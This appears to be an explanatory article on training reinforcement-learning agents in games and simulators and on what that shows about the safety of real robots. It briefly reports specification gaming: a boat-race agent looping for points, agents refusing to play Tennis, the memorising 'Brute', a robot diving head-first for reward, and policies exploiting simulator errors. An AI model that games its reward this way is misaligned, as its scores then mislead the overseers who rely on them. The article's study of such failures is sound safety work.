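# Games and simulators as training grounds for reinforcement learning, and what they can show about the safety of real robots

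## Reinforcement learning, games and simulators

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scored well. The method needs many trials, and most of the early ones fail. Researchers therefore do much of the training in games and simulators, where a failed trial uses only a little computing time, rather than on machines that can break or hurt someone. How much the results show about the safety of real robots depends on the kind of game or simulator used and on the kind of harm being considered.

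### The learning loop

The learning program is called the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and it is now usually a neural network. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase the total reward.

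In Pong, the 1972 arcade game, two players slide paddles up and down to return a ball, and a player scores when the opponent misses. Suppose an agent controls the left paddle. Its observation is the picture on the screen, or preferably the last few pictures, since a single one does not show which way the ball is moving. Its three actions are to move up, move down or stay put. The reward is +1 when it wins a point, −1 when it loses one and 0 on every other step. At first the policy is close to random, so the paddle moves erratically and usually misses the ball. Occasionally the paddle happens to be in the way and the agent wins the point. After a batch of games, the learning algorithm adjusts the network slightly to make actions followed by a good result more likely and actions followed by a bad result less likely. The agent then plays more games with the new policy.

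*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, describes a task very similar to picking up a cup with a robot arm. The actions are the voltages on the motors at each joint, the agent observes the latest joint angles and velocities, and the reward is +1 for each object the arm picks up and puts in place, less a small penalty for jerky motion. For the cup, one would add a camera. The first policy is again close to random, so the arm flails. It knocks the cup over or hits the table, and very occasionally closes the gripper on the handle. The update then works exactly as it did in Pong.

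Under the textbook's rule, the environment is everything the agent cannot change at will, including the robot's own motors, linkages and sensors. An artificial environment for the arm therefore has to reproduce the arm as well as the cup and the table. The paddle in Pong is also part of the environment, but the game's code defines it completely, and it never wears out.

An episode is one attempt from start to finish, and a reset returns the environment to a starting state before the next one. Resetting Pong only requires overwriting some numbers in memory, but after each attempt with the arm, somebody has to pick up the cup, wipe the table and check the gripper, perhaps ten thousand times.

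### Return and exploration

The quantity the agent learns to increase is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. A reward $k$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^{k-1}$. If a good stroke in Pong wins the point 20 steps later, that point adds 0.83 to the return when $\gamma$ is 0.99, but only 0.14 when $\gamma$ is 0.9, so an agent with a low discount rate gives little weight to later rewards. Discounting also keeps the sum finite for a robot that never stops working. A reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

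An exercise in the textbook chapter shows why the definition matters. The designers of a maze robot give it +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, and define the return as the undiscounted sum of rewards. The robot shows no improvement, because a run that takes an hour to escape earns the same return as one that goes straight to the exit. Likewise, smashing a cup lowers the return only if the designers set a penalty for it.

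The training loop does not label an action as bad before the agent tries it. One way to estimate an action's value is to average the returns that followed it, and this average converges to the true value as the number of trials grows. An untried action has no returns to average. If slow reaches sometimes get the cup, an agent that only repeats what has worked will keep reaching slowly. It will not learn that a faster reach does better, or that an even faster one flings the cup across the room. A neural network can extrapolate from similar actions, but the result is a guess until the agent tries the action.

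Exploration means trying actions whose results the agent does not yet know. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that many standard methods assume the agent selects every available action in every state infinitely often. The worst available action in Pong loses a point, but the arm's available actions include full voltage towards the table or a person's hand. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) note in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* that collecting data means running partly trained policies, which must avoid catastrophe while still making the errors they learn from.

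### Three kinds of artificial environment

Mathematically, an environment is a set of probabilities $p(s', r \mid s, a)$, where $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ is the probability of reaching next state $s'$ and receiving reward $r$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Nobody knows these probabilities exactly for a physical robot. An artificial environment supplies a substitute, which can come from a game, a physics simulator or a learned world model.

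| | Game | Physics simulator | Learned world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | Designers, for human players or for research | Engineers, who write the equations and measure or estimate the parameters | A training algorithm, from recorded data |
| What it imitates | Usually no machine; it has its own rules | A particular machine and its surroundings | Whatever the recordings show, whether a game or a physical scene |
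| Speed | Often much faster than real time, in thousands of copies | Up to thousands of robots at once on a graphics processor; slower with complex contacts and camera images | From real-time video down to minutes for one planned action |
| Physical counterpart | Rarely | Yes | Only if the recordings came from one |

The software an environment runs on does not determine whether it is a game or a simulator. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 200 works on world models, sorts conventional simulators into physics engines, game engines and ready-made training environments. The last group includes both a collection of Atari games and CARLA, a driving simulator. A game engine can also host either an invented world or a careful copy of a warehouse robot.

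Games appeal to researchers for their speed as well as their clear scores. *Using Unity to Help Solve Intelligence* (Carter, Sanchez and colleagues, 2020), which describes how the company DeepMind builds its training environments, says that to AI researchers a game is "just a stream of data". The researchers let each game run as fast as the processor allows, at an uneven pace that would annoy a human player, and a single agent can learn from thousands of copies at once. The paper rates DeepMind Lab, which is based on the shooter Quake III Arena, as excellent for learning navigation but poor for learning how objects move and interact. The Unity engine has more realistic physics, but that alone does not make a simulated world a model of any particular machine.

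In a physics simulator, engineers describe a machine's parts by mass, shape, friction and motor strength, and the program computes the resulting motion in small time steps. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, describe the simulator as replacing the real dynamics and sensor readings with approximations. These are never perfect, at least partly because friction, noise and sensor delay are too complicated to compute in full. They call the resulting difference between the real and simulated environments the reality gap.

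Approximating the physics gives researchers speed and control. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) cites Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs the physics and the learning on the same graphics processor. Isaac Gym's developers report speed-ups of 100 to 1,000 times over pipelines that simulate on an ordinary processor, enough to train a four-legged robot's walking policy in minutes. Simulators can also be reset exactly, so a researcher can return to the instant before a grasp failed and replay it with a different action or a more slippery cup, which no physical laboratory can do. *Physical AI* cautions that findings of this kind concern the simulator's model. A policy's success at a certain simulated friction is evidence about a real surface only after someone has checked the simulator against measurements.

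A **learned world model** replaces a simulator's hand-written equations with a neural network. The network trains on recordings of actions and what followed them, then predicts the next observation when an agent or a person acts. Some of these models imitate games. The systems listed in *Matrix-Game 4.0* (2026) include GameNGen, which generates the shooter DOOM at 20 frames a second on a single chip, and DIAMOND, which trains agents inside such a model. Other models generate scenes that no designer laid out. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 turns a text description into an environment that users can move through at 24 frames a second. Google DeepMind reports that interaction stays largely consistent for several minutes and that the model's visual memory lasts about one minute.

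Smooth pictures are weak evidence of a sound environment. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) distinguishes visual continuity from a persistent world state, in which objects keep their identity and properties and change according to rules when the agent intervenes. Wang and colleagues attribute the weakness to the method, because these networks sample from patterns in their training data and do not solve for physical motion. They also found that only 6 of 163 papers presenting such models offered a way to query the state of objects or the physical parameters while the model runs. With the other models, anyone counting collisions has to infer them from the pictures. Another flaw may be worse for safety work. *Physical AI* explains that a model trained on successful demonstrations has few failures in its training data, so it tends to predict that actions succeed.

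These differences change the meaning of a good result. "The agent works in Pong" is a claim about Pong, and perhaps about the learning algorithm. The game's code is the whole of the reality it refers to, so a high enough score proves it. "The policy works in a simulator of this arm" is a claim about a program too, but people make it because they expect something of a metal arm, and the expectation can be wrong. Aljalbout and colleagues define the size of the error as the performance gap,

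$$G_{\text{perf}} = |J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|,$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of the policy $\pi$ in each environment. Somebody with the arm and the simulator can measure both terms. For Pong the second term does not exist, because there is no machine for the policy to run on. Most games are like Pong in this respect. Even a racing game, which does show cars, has cars that its designers tuned for the player's enjoyment.

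A large reality gap does not always produce a large performance gap. A policy that is robust to the differences between the simulated arm and the real one can score about equally well on both.

### Harm during training and harm after deployment

While a robot arm trains in simulation, it cannot strip its gears, burn out a motor, hit a bystander or damage a cup, table or wall. A legged robot learning to get up after a fall has to fall many times, and in simulation those falls damage nothing. This protection does not depend on the simulator's accuracy. A simulator with gravity at half its true strength would protect the laboratory just as well as a perfect one, because no real robot is moving.

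After deployment, the policy controls a real arm, and the same harms become possible again. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can score very well in simulation by exploiting modelling errors and corner cases, and that running it on hardware can then endanger the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby. For example, an arm might break ten thousand simulated cups before it learns to hold one with just enough force. If those cups were all dry and the first real cup is wet, the real cup slips.

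Training in simulation prevents harm during training even if the simulator is inaccurate, but it prevents harm after deployment only if what the policy learned carries over to the real robot. A perfect safety record during training is therefore not evidence that the robot will be safe once deployed. Being able to restart after every failure can even leave a policy less prepared for deployment. *Physical AI* gives the example of a simulator that resets the episode as soon as an object slips. This saves computing time, but the policy never learns to recover from a slip, which the deployed robot will need to do.

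Researchers who work on safe reinforcement learning also distinguish safety during training from safety afterward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) observed that much recent work produced policies that were safe after training, while safety during training remained an open problem. Their method adds a mechanism that intervenes to keep the agent safe while it learns, and they prove guarantees both for training and for deployment without the mechanism. Bharadhwaj and colleagues likewise put an upper bound on the probability of catastrophic failure at every round of training. Such methods matter most where accurate simulation is unavailable. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* states that securing only the finished policy is enough for systems that can train in an accurate simulation, but that many real systems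 cannot.

Exploration can also be split between simulation and the real world. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) argues that doing more of it in simulation leaves less opportunity for catastrophe, but that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary because many complex situations cannot be simulated perfectly. It suggests learning about danger in simulation and then exploring more conservatively in the real world.

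That suggestion blurs the boundary between training and deployment. *Absolutist AI* (2023) notes that people will want systems to keep learning after release from the sandbox, the closed environment in which they trained. A system that keeps learning also keeps exploring, so it sometimes takes actions that are not the best available, and a few of those could be catastrophic. For example, a robot arm that keeps adjusting its grip in somebody's kitchen is still in training, and its mistakes can break real cups.

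## Experiments in games: what they make possible and what they have shown

Learning programs played games long before they controlled robots. In 1959 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, described a checkers program that played against a copy of itself and adjusted the weights in a formula for rating board positions. He reported that after eight or ten hours of machine play, it played better than he did. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, built TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that rated positions with a neural network instead of a formula. It learned by playing itself, for about 1.5 million games in one version, and came close to the best human players.

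Samuel and Tesauro each wrote a program for one game of their own choosing, so their methods may be good in general or may just happen to suit those games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) addressed this problem with software that lets a single program play many games on the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Companies and hobbyists wrote more than 500 games for it, all playable with the same joystick, which allows 18 actions. The console has only 128 bytes of working memory, so a modern computer can imitate it easily.

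The researchers had three reasons for choosing these games. The games are varied enough that doing well across them supports a claim of generality. Each is interesting enough to represent situations an agent might face in practice. And the programmers who made them were trying to sell cartridges and had no stake in the experiment. This independence matters because a researcher who builds both the agent and the test can easily build a test that favors the agent without meaning to.

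Bellemare and colleagues also took care not to overestimate their methods. They tuned them on five games and then tested them on 50 others, picked at random from a filtered list. Testing on separate games showed that one method, which tried to detect objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the first five and much worse on the rest.

### What a game supplies

The Arcade Learning Environment turns each game cartridge into a standard reinforcement learning problem. The reward is usually the change in score since the previous frame, or still picture of the game, and a reset command starts a new episode. The console draws 60 frames a second, but the emulator, a program that imitates it, can produce up to 6,000, and a laboratory can run as many copies as it has processors for. People can play the same games, so their scores can be used for comparison. In the game H.E.R.O., for example, a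 score of 6,459 is slightly above a beginner's 6,087 and far above the 712 scored by random play.

The emulator can also save its entire state and restore it later. Bellemare and colleagues used this to build a player that does not learn. Before each move, it tries many continuations from the saved state, then returns to that state and makes the most promising move. In the game Asterix it scored 290,700, against 987 for the best learning agent. However, each move took around 15 seconds to compute, and the game calls for 12 decisions a second. The emulator therefore had to be paused during each search, which a real robot could not do with a cup slipping from its grip.

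The built-in score is convenient but can mislead. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) warns that in some games an agent can maximise its score by collecting small rewards in a loop while ignoring what a human player would consider the point of the game, as an agent in a boat race did. In Tennis and Double Dunk, a policy of refusing to play scored higher than the first learning agents because it never lost a point.

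How researchers process the score also affects what an agent learns. Point values vary widely between games, so many Atari agents learn only from the sign of each reward, +1, 0 or −1. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) notes that the agent then cannot distinguish large rewards from small ones. In an arcade game, this may lower the score somewhat. If engineers processed a robot arm's penalties this way, a scratched table and a broken wrist would carry the same penalty.

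### How much play the best-known agents used

The most influential Atari agent is the deep Q-network, or DQN, which DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2015. It learned from the screen's pixels and the score. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that DQN beat earlier learning methods in 43 of 49 games, using the same network design and settings for every game. On a scale where random play is 0 and a professional games tester is 100, it scored above 75 in more than half of the 49 games. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, it learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind it.

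This took 200 million frames per game, which Machado and colleagues convert to about 38 days of play at normal speed. DeepMind trained a new network for each game, so training on all 49 games took more than five years of play. At the emulator's top speed, generating 200 million frames would take about nine hours, not counting learning time.

Frame counts are easy to misread. The games run at 60 frames a second, but DQN chooses an action only once every four frames, and the emulator repeats that action for all four. Running the emulator takes much less computation than choosing an action, so skipping frames lets the agent play roughly four times as much with about the same computation. The 200 million game frames therefore contain 50 million decisions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), which improved on DQN, gives both numbers for the same training run. *Go-Explore*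 (2019) calls them game frames and training frames, and notes that it can be hard to know which of them a reported number refers to. In the 2013 paper, for example, an early DQN trained for "10 million frames", which is about 46 hours of play if these are game frames and nearly eight days if they are training frames.

Later agents learned larger games through far more play. In StarCraft II, a strategy game, each player runs an economy and commands an army while seeing only part of the map. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that the company first trained a network to imitate recorded human games, then had a league of agents learn by playing one another. The league ran for 14 days with thousands of games in parallel, giving each agent up to 200 years of play. The program beat two professional players 5–0.

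In those matches, AlphaStar played only one of the game's three races, on one map, and could observe everything visible to its side at once, while a person has to move a camera. One of the two professionals later won an exhibition match against a version that had trained for seven days and did have to move the camera. In October 2019 DeepMind (2019) called the January program preliminary and presented a successor that played through a camera. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* places that successor above 99.8% of ranked human players, with all three races. The figure of 200 years applies to the January agents.

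OpenAI Five, OpenAI's agent for Dota 2, a game between two teams of five, beat the world champions in April 2019. According to OpenAI, the agent had accumulated about 45,000 years of self-play over ten months, at 250 years a day. Training did not run continuously during those months. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) gives 180 days of actual training, which at 250 years a day comes to 45,000 years.

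Each of these games ran at about half normal speed. The team found that slowing the games down let slightly more than twice as many run at once, which increased the total amount of play. A game environment can therefore supply centuries of play in a day even if no single game runs fast.

| Agent | Play during training | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | About 38 days for each game | Random play | Above 75% of a professional tester's level in more than half of 49 games |
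| AlphaStar (January 2019) | Up to 200 years for each agent, in 14 days | Imitation of human games | Beat two professionals 5–0 |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | About 45,000 years, in 180 training days | Random play | Beat the world champions 2–0 |

These are the amounts the projects used, and a later project could need less. Berner and colleagues trained a second Dota agent from scratch once the software was final. Training took two months and about a fifth of the computing used for OpenAI Five, and the new agent won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. But even a fifth of 45,000 years is far too long for a robot arm, which cannot run faster than real time, and matching DQN's 38 days of experience would take the arm 38 days of uninterrupted trials.

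OpenAI also let the public play against its agent, partly to see how it would handle unusual play, which one match against champions could not show. The agent won 99.4% of 7,257 games. In 3,140 of those wins the human team had abandoned the game, and without them the figure is 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams beat the agent, winning 42 games in total. The agent played only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, relied on hand-written rules to buy its equipment, and received a list of about 16,000 numbers at each step instead of an image. Rendering every frame would have taken many times as much computing. A robot has no such list of exact positions and has to estimate them from its sensors.

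### Agents that memorised moves

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers. In almost all its games, the same actions from the same start produce exactly the same result. This makes experiments easy to repeat, but it also means that an agent can get a high score by memorizing a sequence of joystick movements, without responding to anything on the screen.

Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with an algorithm called the Brute. It records the sequences of actions it has tried and the points they earned, replays the best one so far, and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one. In Asterix and Space Invaders it scored about twice as much as DQN. In an earlier comparison, which used a different test procedure, it outscored the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

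The remedy they proposed is called sticky actions. At every frame there is a fixed probability $\varsigma$ that the environment ignores the agent's new choice and repeats whatever it executed last:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is the action the agent has chosen and $A_t$ is the one the game receives. Machado and colleagues set $\varsigma$ to 0.25, so a new action takes effect at once three times out of four and is delayed by two or more frames only one time in 16. An agent that watches the screen can adjust to this. Such delays are disastrous for a memorised sequence, because the chance that 20 changes of action in a row all take effect on time is $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%.

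The scores below are averages over the last 100 episodes of training, after 50 million frames.

| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

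DQN's scores fell only a little, so it must have been responding to the screen, but the Brute's scores collapsed. Before the change, the Brute would have ranked first in a table of Asterix results, and the scores would not have shown why. Researchers already used milder remedies, such as starting each test game with a random number of idle frames, but Machado and colleagues note that algorithms like the Brute still do well under them because everything after the start remains predictable.

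### Agents that memorised levels

Sticky actions disturb the timing of an agent's moves but not the game's layout. An agent that meets the same walls and enemies in every episode can still memorize what to do at each spot, then fail when a wall is in a different place. To measure this, researchers need many levels for training and many separate ones for testing.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game built to measure how well agents generalize. A character starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin at the right. A program generates each level from a random number, so the supply is practically unlimited. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited stream, for 256 million steps each. They then tested every agent on levels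 that none had seen in training. They also compared the basic network design DeepMind had used for DQN with a deeper one called IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

| Training levels | Basic network: training | Basic network: new levels | Deeper network: training | Deeper network: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
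| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both agents are nearly perfect in training but fail a third of the new levels. The deeper network almost closes this gap at 4,000 levels, while the basic one still shows a small gap at 16,000. The number of levels needed also depends heavily on the task. In a second game, where the agent navigates random mazes and sees only the area around it, the gap is still more than five percentage points with 32,000 training mazes and is gone at 128,000.

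Procgen extended the test to 16 games with generated levels. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) found that agents largely memorised small training sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on new ones. They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, roughly as in an Atari game, with each episode starting at level one and moving on only after a success. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

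They concluded that sticky actions address the memorisation problem only superficially, because the agent keeps meeting nearly identical states. In the CoinRun experiments, however, replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones improved its results on new levels more than any of the standard remedies for memorisation did, including dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random during training. Random disturbance can therefore help a lot, but it does not replace varied levels, and measuring how much it helps requires levels the agent has never seen.

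There are two reasons to be cautious about applying these results to robots. First, CoinRun's training and test levels come from the same generator, so an agent that does as well on the test levels as on the training levels has shown that it can handle more levels of the same kind. A robot trained in generated kitchens would have to work in real ones, which do not come from that generator. The CoinRun paper reviews an earlier study in which success on levels designed by people depended strongly on which generator had supplied the training levels. Second, the coin is always at the far right, so we cannot tell from a good score whether an agent learned to reach the coin or to run right. Later safety experiments exposed this weakness.

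CoinRun and Procgen also gave up one of the advantages of Atari, because the researchers who wanted to measure generalisation designed the games themselves. They made CoinRun easy enough for existing algorithms to learn. The organisers of a 2020 competition partly addressed this by letting entrants develop their methods on the 16 public Procgen games and then including four unpublished games in the evaluation, as *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes.

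### Are games too simple and orderly?

Many researchers doubt that success in such tidy environments is good evidence of how an agent would perform in the physical world. A game has exact rules and no parts that wear out, it usually supplies observations on time, and in a typical experiment it pauses while the agent computes. The organisers of the Procgen competition called it a significant flaw that the Atari games do not require agents to generalise in any meaningful way, since so many real tasks do. Machado and colleagues similarly argue that the Brute's approach is unlikely to work elsewhere, because in most problems of interest nobody can reproduce a sequence of states and actions exactly.

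Defenders of games reply that the simplicity is deliberate. Bellemare and colleagues acknowledged that Atari games are far simpler than modern ones, but thought their difficulty was right for the methods of 2012. A simple environment also makes it easier to find the cause of a result. The CoinRun researchers could attribute the difference between 66.8% and 90.0% to the number of training levels because they had changed nothing else. In a real kitchen, the light, the cups and the wear on the gripper would also have varied.

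Researchers can also add controlled amounts of unpredictability, as with sticky actions and generated levels, or choose messier games. In Dota 2, much of the map is hidden, opponents are inventive, and the publisher regularly changes the rules. Berner and colleagues moved OpenAI Five to a new version of the game eight days before it played the champions. They could do this because they had developed methods for transferring a trained network to changed software and continuing to train it.

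This is a good defence of games as a place to compare learning methods, but it gives much less support to claims about real robots. Berner and colleagues suggest that their methods could solve any continuous contest between two teams, provided that hundreds of thousands of simulated copies can run at once. A robot's work in a kitchen meets that condition only if somebody first builds a good enough simulator of the kitchen. DeepMind hoped that league training would help to make AI systems safer and more robust, because it favours strategies that are hard to defeat. The evidence for that came from StarCraft, where the worst outcome is a lost match. Several groups have since tested directly how much of what an agent learns in games is useful to a robot.

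### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small games that people could solve and the best AI models of the time could not. This weakened, in one respect, the criticism that games are too simple. The games come without instructions, so the player has to find out by acting what the controls do and what counts as winning. DQN had 38 days of play in which to learn an Atari game, whereas a model taking ARC-AGI-3 has to work out an unfamiliar game as it plays.

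People can solve all of the environments, while the leading AI models scored under 1% at release. To play, a model needs a harness, which is software that passes it observations from the game and sends back its actions.

The older agents also depended on the software between them and the game. OpenAI Five bought equipment according to hand-written rules, and AlphaStar could play without moving a camera. A game score therefore measures an agent together with the software around it, and two scores are comparable only if both agents had the same help from that software.

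## Studies of trial-and-error learning on physical robots

DQN made 50 million decisions in each Atari game. A robot arm making ten decisions a second would need about 58 days without a pause to make as many. If each attempt lasts ten seconds and a person then takes ten seconds to reset the task, for example by putting a cup back, the total doubles to 116 days. If that person works eight hours a day, the project takes nearly a year, not counting repairs.

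Many roboticists conclude that robots should not learn on physical hardware. Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, say that learning a stable two-legged gait takes tens of millions of interactions, or months of continuous operation. They consider training directly on such robots too expensive and too unsafe, because it wears out the machine, risks catastrophic failures and requires people to supervise and reset it.

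The weak point in this calculation is the number of decisions. DQN used fifty million, but a four-legged robot has since learned to walk with fewer than 20,000.

### Rooms full of grasping arms

Google's researchers first dealt with the problem by running many robots at once. For *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) used 6 to 14 arms at a time and collected about 800,000 grasp attempts in two months. Each arm had an over-the-shoulder camera and reached into a metal bin of household and office objects. A neural network used the camera image to predict the probability that a proposed movement would lead to a successful grasp. The arm followed the most promising movement, and the system updated this choice two to five times a second.

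The network learned to predict outcomes rather than learning a policy directly. The researchers interpret the method as a type of reinforcement learning because the arms gathered about half of the data by acting on the latest network's predictions, and the network was then retrained on the results.

The arms scored their own grasps, so people did little except change the objects and switch the system on. A grasp counted as successful if the fingers stopped more than a centimetre apart, because that meant there was something between them. To detect thin objects, the system also dropped whatever the arm was holding and compared pictures of the bin from before and after the drop.

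Random movements succeeded on 10–30% of attempts. With unfamiliar objects, the trained system failed on 20 of 100 attempts, compared with 35 for a hand-designed system that used a depth camera. In a harder test, the arm had to empty a bin. Its failure rate over the first ten grasps fell as the training data grew, from 52.5% with roughly the first eighth of the data to 25% with half of it and 10% with all of it. Each of these three rates is based on only 40 grasps.

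*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) applied a full reinforcement learning algorithm to the same task. The reward was 1 for lifting an object and 0 for failing, with a small penalty for each step. Seven arms made 580,000 attempts in about 800 robot hours, spread over four months. That is about 114 hours per arm, or less than five days, so most of the four months went to something other than grasping. A hand-written policy that succeeded 15–30% of the time made the early attempts, and the learned policy took over once it succeeded 50% of the time.

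After training on the stored attempts alone, the policy picked up unfamiliar objects 87% of the time. It then made another 28,000 attempts while training continued, adding less than 5% more data, and the figure rose to 96%. Kalashnikov and colleagues suggest that the new attempts exposed cases where the network had overestimated the chance of success, and that old data is less effective at this because an earlier policy chose the actions. The final policy also learned to re-grip an object that was slipping, and in one case knocked over a ketchup bottle to make it easier to pick up.

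Both projects used a task in which failure does almost no harm. An arm on a fixed base cannot fall over, a dropped sponge lands back in the bin, and the next attempt can start from wherever things ended up. Even so, the grippers in the 2016 study wore down unevenly, and by the end their fingers had visibly different shapes. Levine and colleagues also thought their system was unlikely to work well on shelves, because it had practiced only on flat surfaces.

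### Learning to walk in an hour or less

Walking is harder to learn on a physical robot because the robot falls while it is learning. Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, nevertheless trained a four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, to walk from scratch in about 20 minutes. The A1 has 12 joints, and its policy chose target positions for them 20 times a second. It learned in fewer than 20,000 decisions, while DQN used about 2,500 times as many on a game. The researchers repeated the experiment four times on foam mats, and the robot learned to walk each time. They also trained it on a memory-foam mattress, a foot of bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail, and each run took about as long.

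The robot began by shuffling slowly backwards. After five minutes it could inch forward, and after ten it was taking large steps but could not keep its balance. By 15 minutes it had settled on a more cautious gait that kept it upright.

Smith and colleagues got more out of each piece of experience without inventing a new algorithm. A standard algorithm of this kind adjusts its estimate of how good each action is once per decision, whereas theirs made 20 adjustments in the twentieth of a second between actions. Reusing data so heavily tends to make the estimates too optimistic, so the team added standard techniques that keep a network from fitting its latest targets too closely. In simulation, several different techniques worked about equally well.

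The 20 minutes don't include the time the researchers spent tuning the controller and the algorithm in simulation, or the training of the policy that gets the robot back on its feet, which they took ready-made. The comparison with DQN is also loose, because DQN learned from images and the A1 used only readings from its own body. No single policy learned to handle all five surfaces. An earlier A1 controller that could handle many kinds of terrain had needed 1.2 billion simulated samples.

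Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022), in *DayDreamer*, trained the same model of robot without a policy for standing up. It started on its back with its legs in the air. It rolled over within five minutes, stood up about 20 minutes later and walked after roughly an hour. The researchers then pushed it with a large pole, and within ten more minutes it had learned to withstand light pushes and to roll back onto its feet after hard ones. They show only one training run, which is enough to establish that a robot can learn this way but not how reliably.

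The robot learned a world model from its own experience, including its falls, while it was operating. It trained its policy on the model's predictions, 16 steps at a time, so most of the trial and error took place inside the model. This makes the line between learning on hardware and learning in simulation less clear than it sounds, because the learned model served as a simulator.

With the same method, two robot arms learned to move objects between bins using camera images. One took 8 hours and the other 10, and both came close to the speed of a person operating the arm. The arm that took 10 hours had trained after sundown to keep the lighting constant. When the sun came up, its performance collapsed, and it needed about five hours of further training to recover. A policy that had stopped learning would have kept performing badly in daylight, but a robot that keeps learning can still do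 a lot of damage during the hours it takes to adapt.

Human help can also shorten training. HIL-SERL, a 2024 system that Levine also worked on, starts from demonstrations and lets a person take over when the arm goes wrong. It learned precise assembly tasks in one to two and a half hours. The person's corrections show the arm what to do and can stop it before it hits something, but they require someone's full attention throughout training.

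### Limits on what the robot can do

The simplest protection is to remove dangerous actions before training starts. Smith and colleagues let each joint of the A1 move only 0.2 to 0.4 radians (about 11 to 23 degrees) on either side of a resting position. The limits also made learning easier. In their simulations, an agent with the full range of movement made no progress. After early trials on the real robot, they also changed the resting position because a different stance led to fewer failures. An episode ended as soon as the body tilted more than 30 degrees.

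Some protections slow learning. Wu and colleagues filtered out rapid changes in the motor commands to protect the motors. Smith and colleagues found in simulation that a similar filter made learning less efficient. The filter makes the effect of an action depend on earlier actions, which the learning algorithm is not designed to handle. Both teams also fitted their robots with a protective shell.

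Limits on movement do not correct a badly chosen reward. In early experiments, Smith and colleagues rewarded the A1 for forward speed measured from the robot's own body. By that measure, a robot pitching onto its head moves forward very quickly, so the A1 learned to dive head first at the floor. The researchers fixed this by measuring speed along the ground. The same mistake in a game would have produced a strange high score, but without the fix the physical robot would have kept diving for as long as training continued.

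### A second policy that prevents falls

A fixed limit applies all the time, even when the robot is perfectly stable. A recovery policy intervenes only when a fall is close. Yang (2022), in *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*, describes a system that Google's robotics researchers built for a legged robot. It works as follows:

1. A learner policy controls the robot and explores as usual.
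2. Software checks the height and tilt of the body. If the body sinks too low or leans too far, the robot has entered what the researchers call the safety trigger set. These are states in which it is close to falling but can still be saved.
3. A recovery policy, trained only to regain stability as quickly as possible, takes over.
4. An approximate model of the robot's motion predicts where it is heading. Once all the predicted states are safe, the learner gets control back.
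5. The learner loses some reward whenever it triggers a recovery, so it gradually learns to stay out of trouble.

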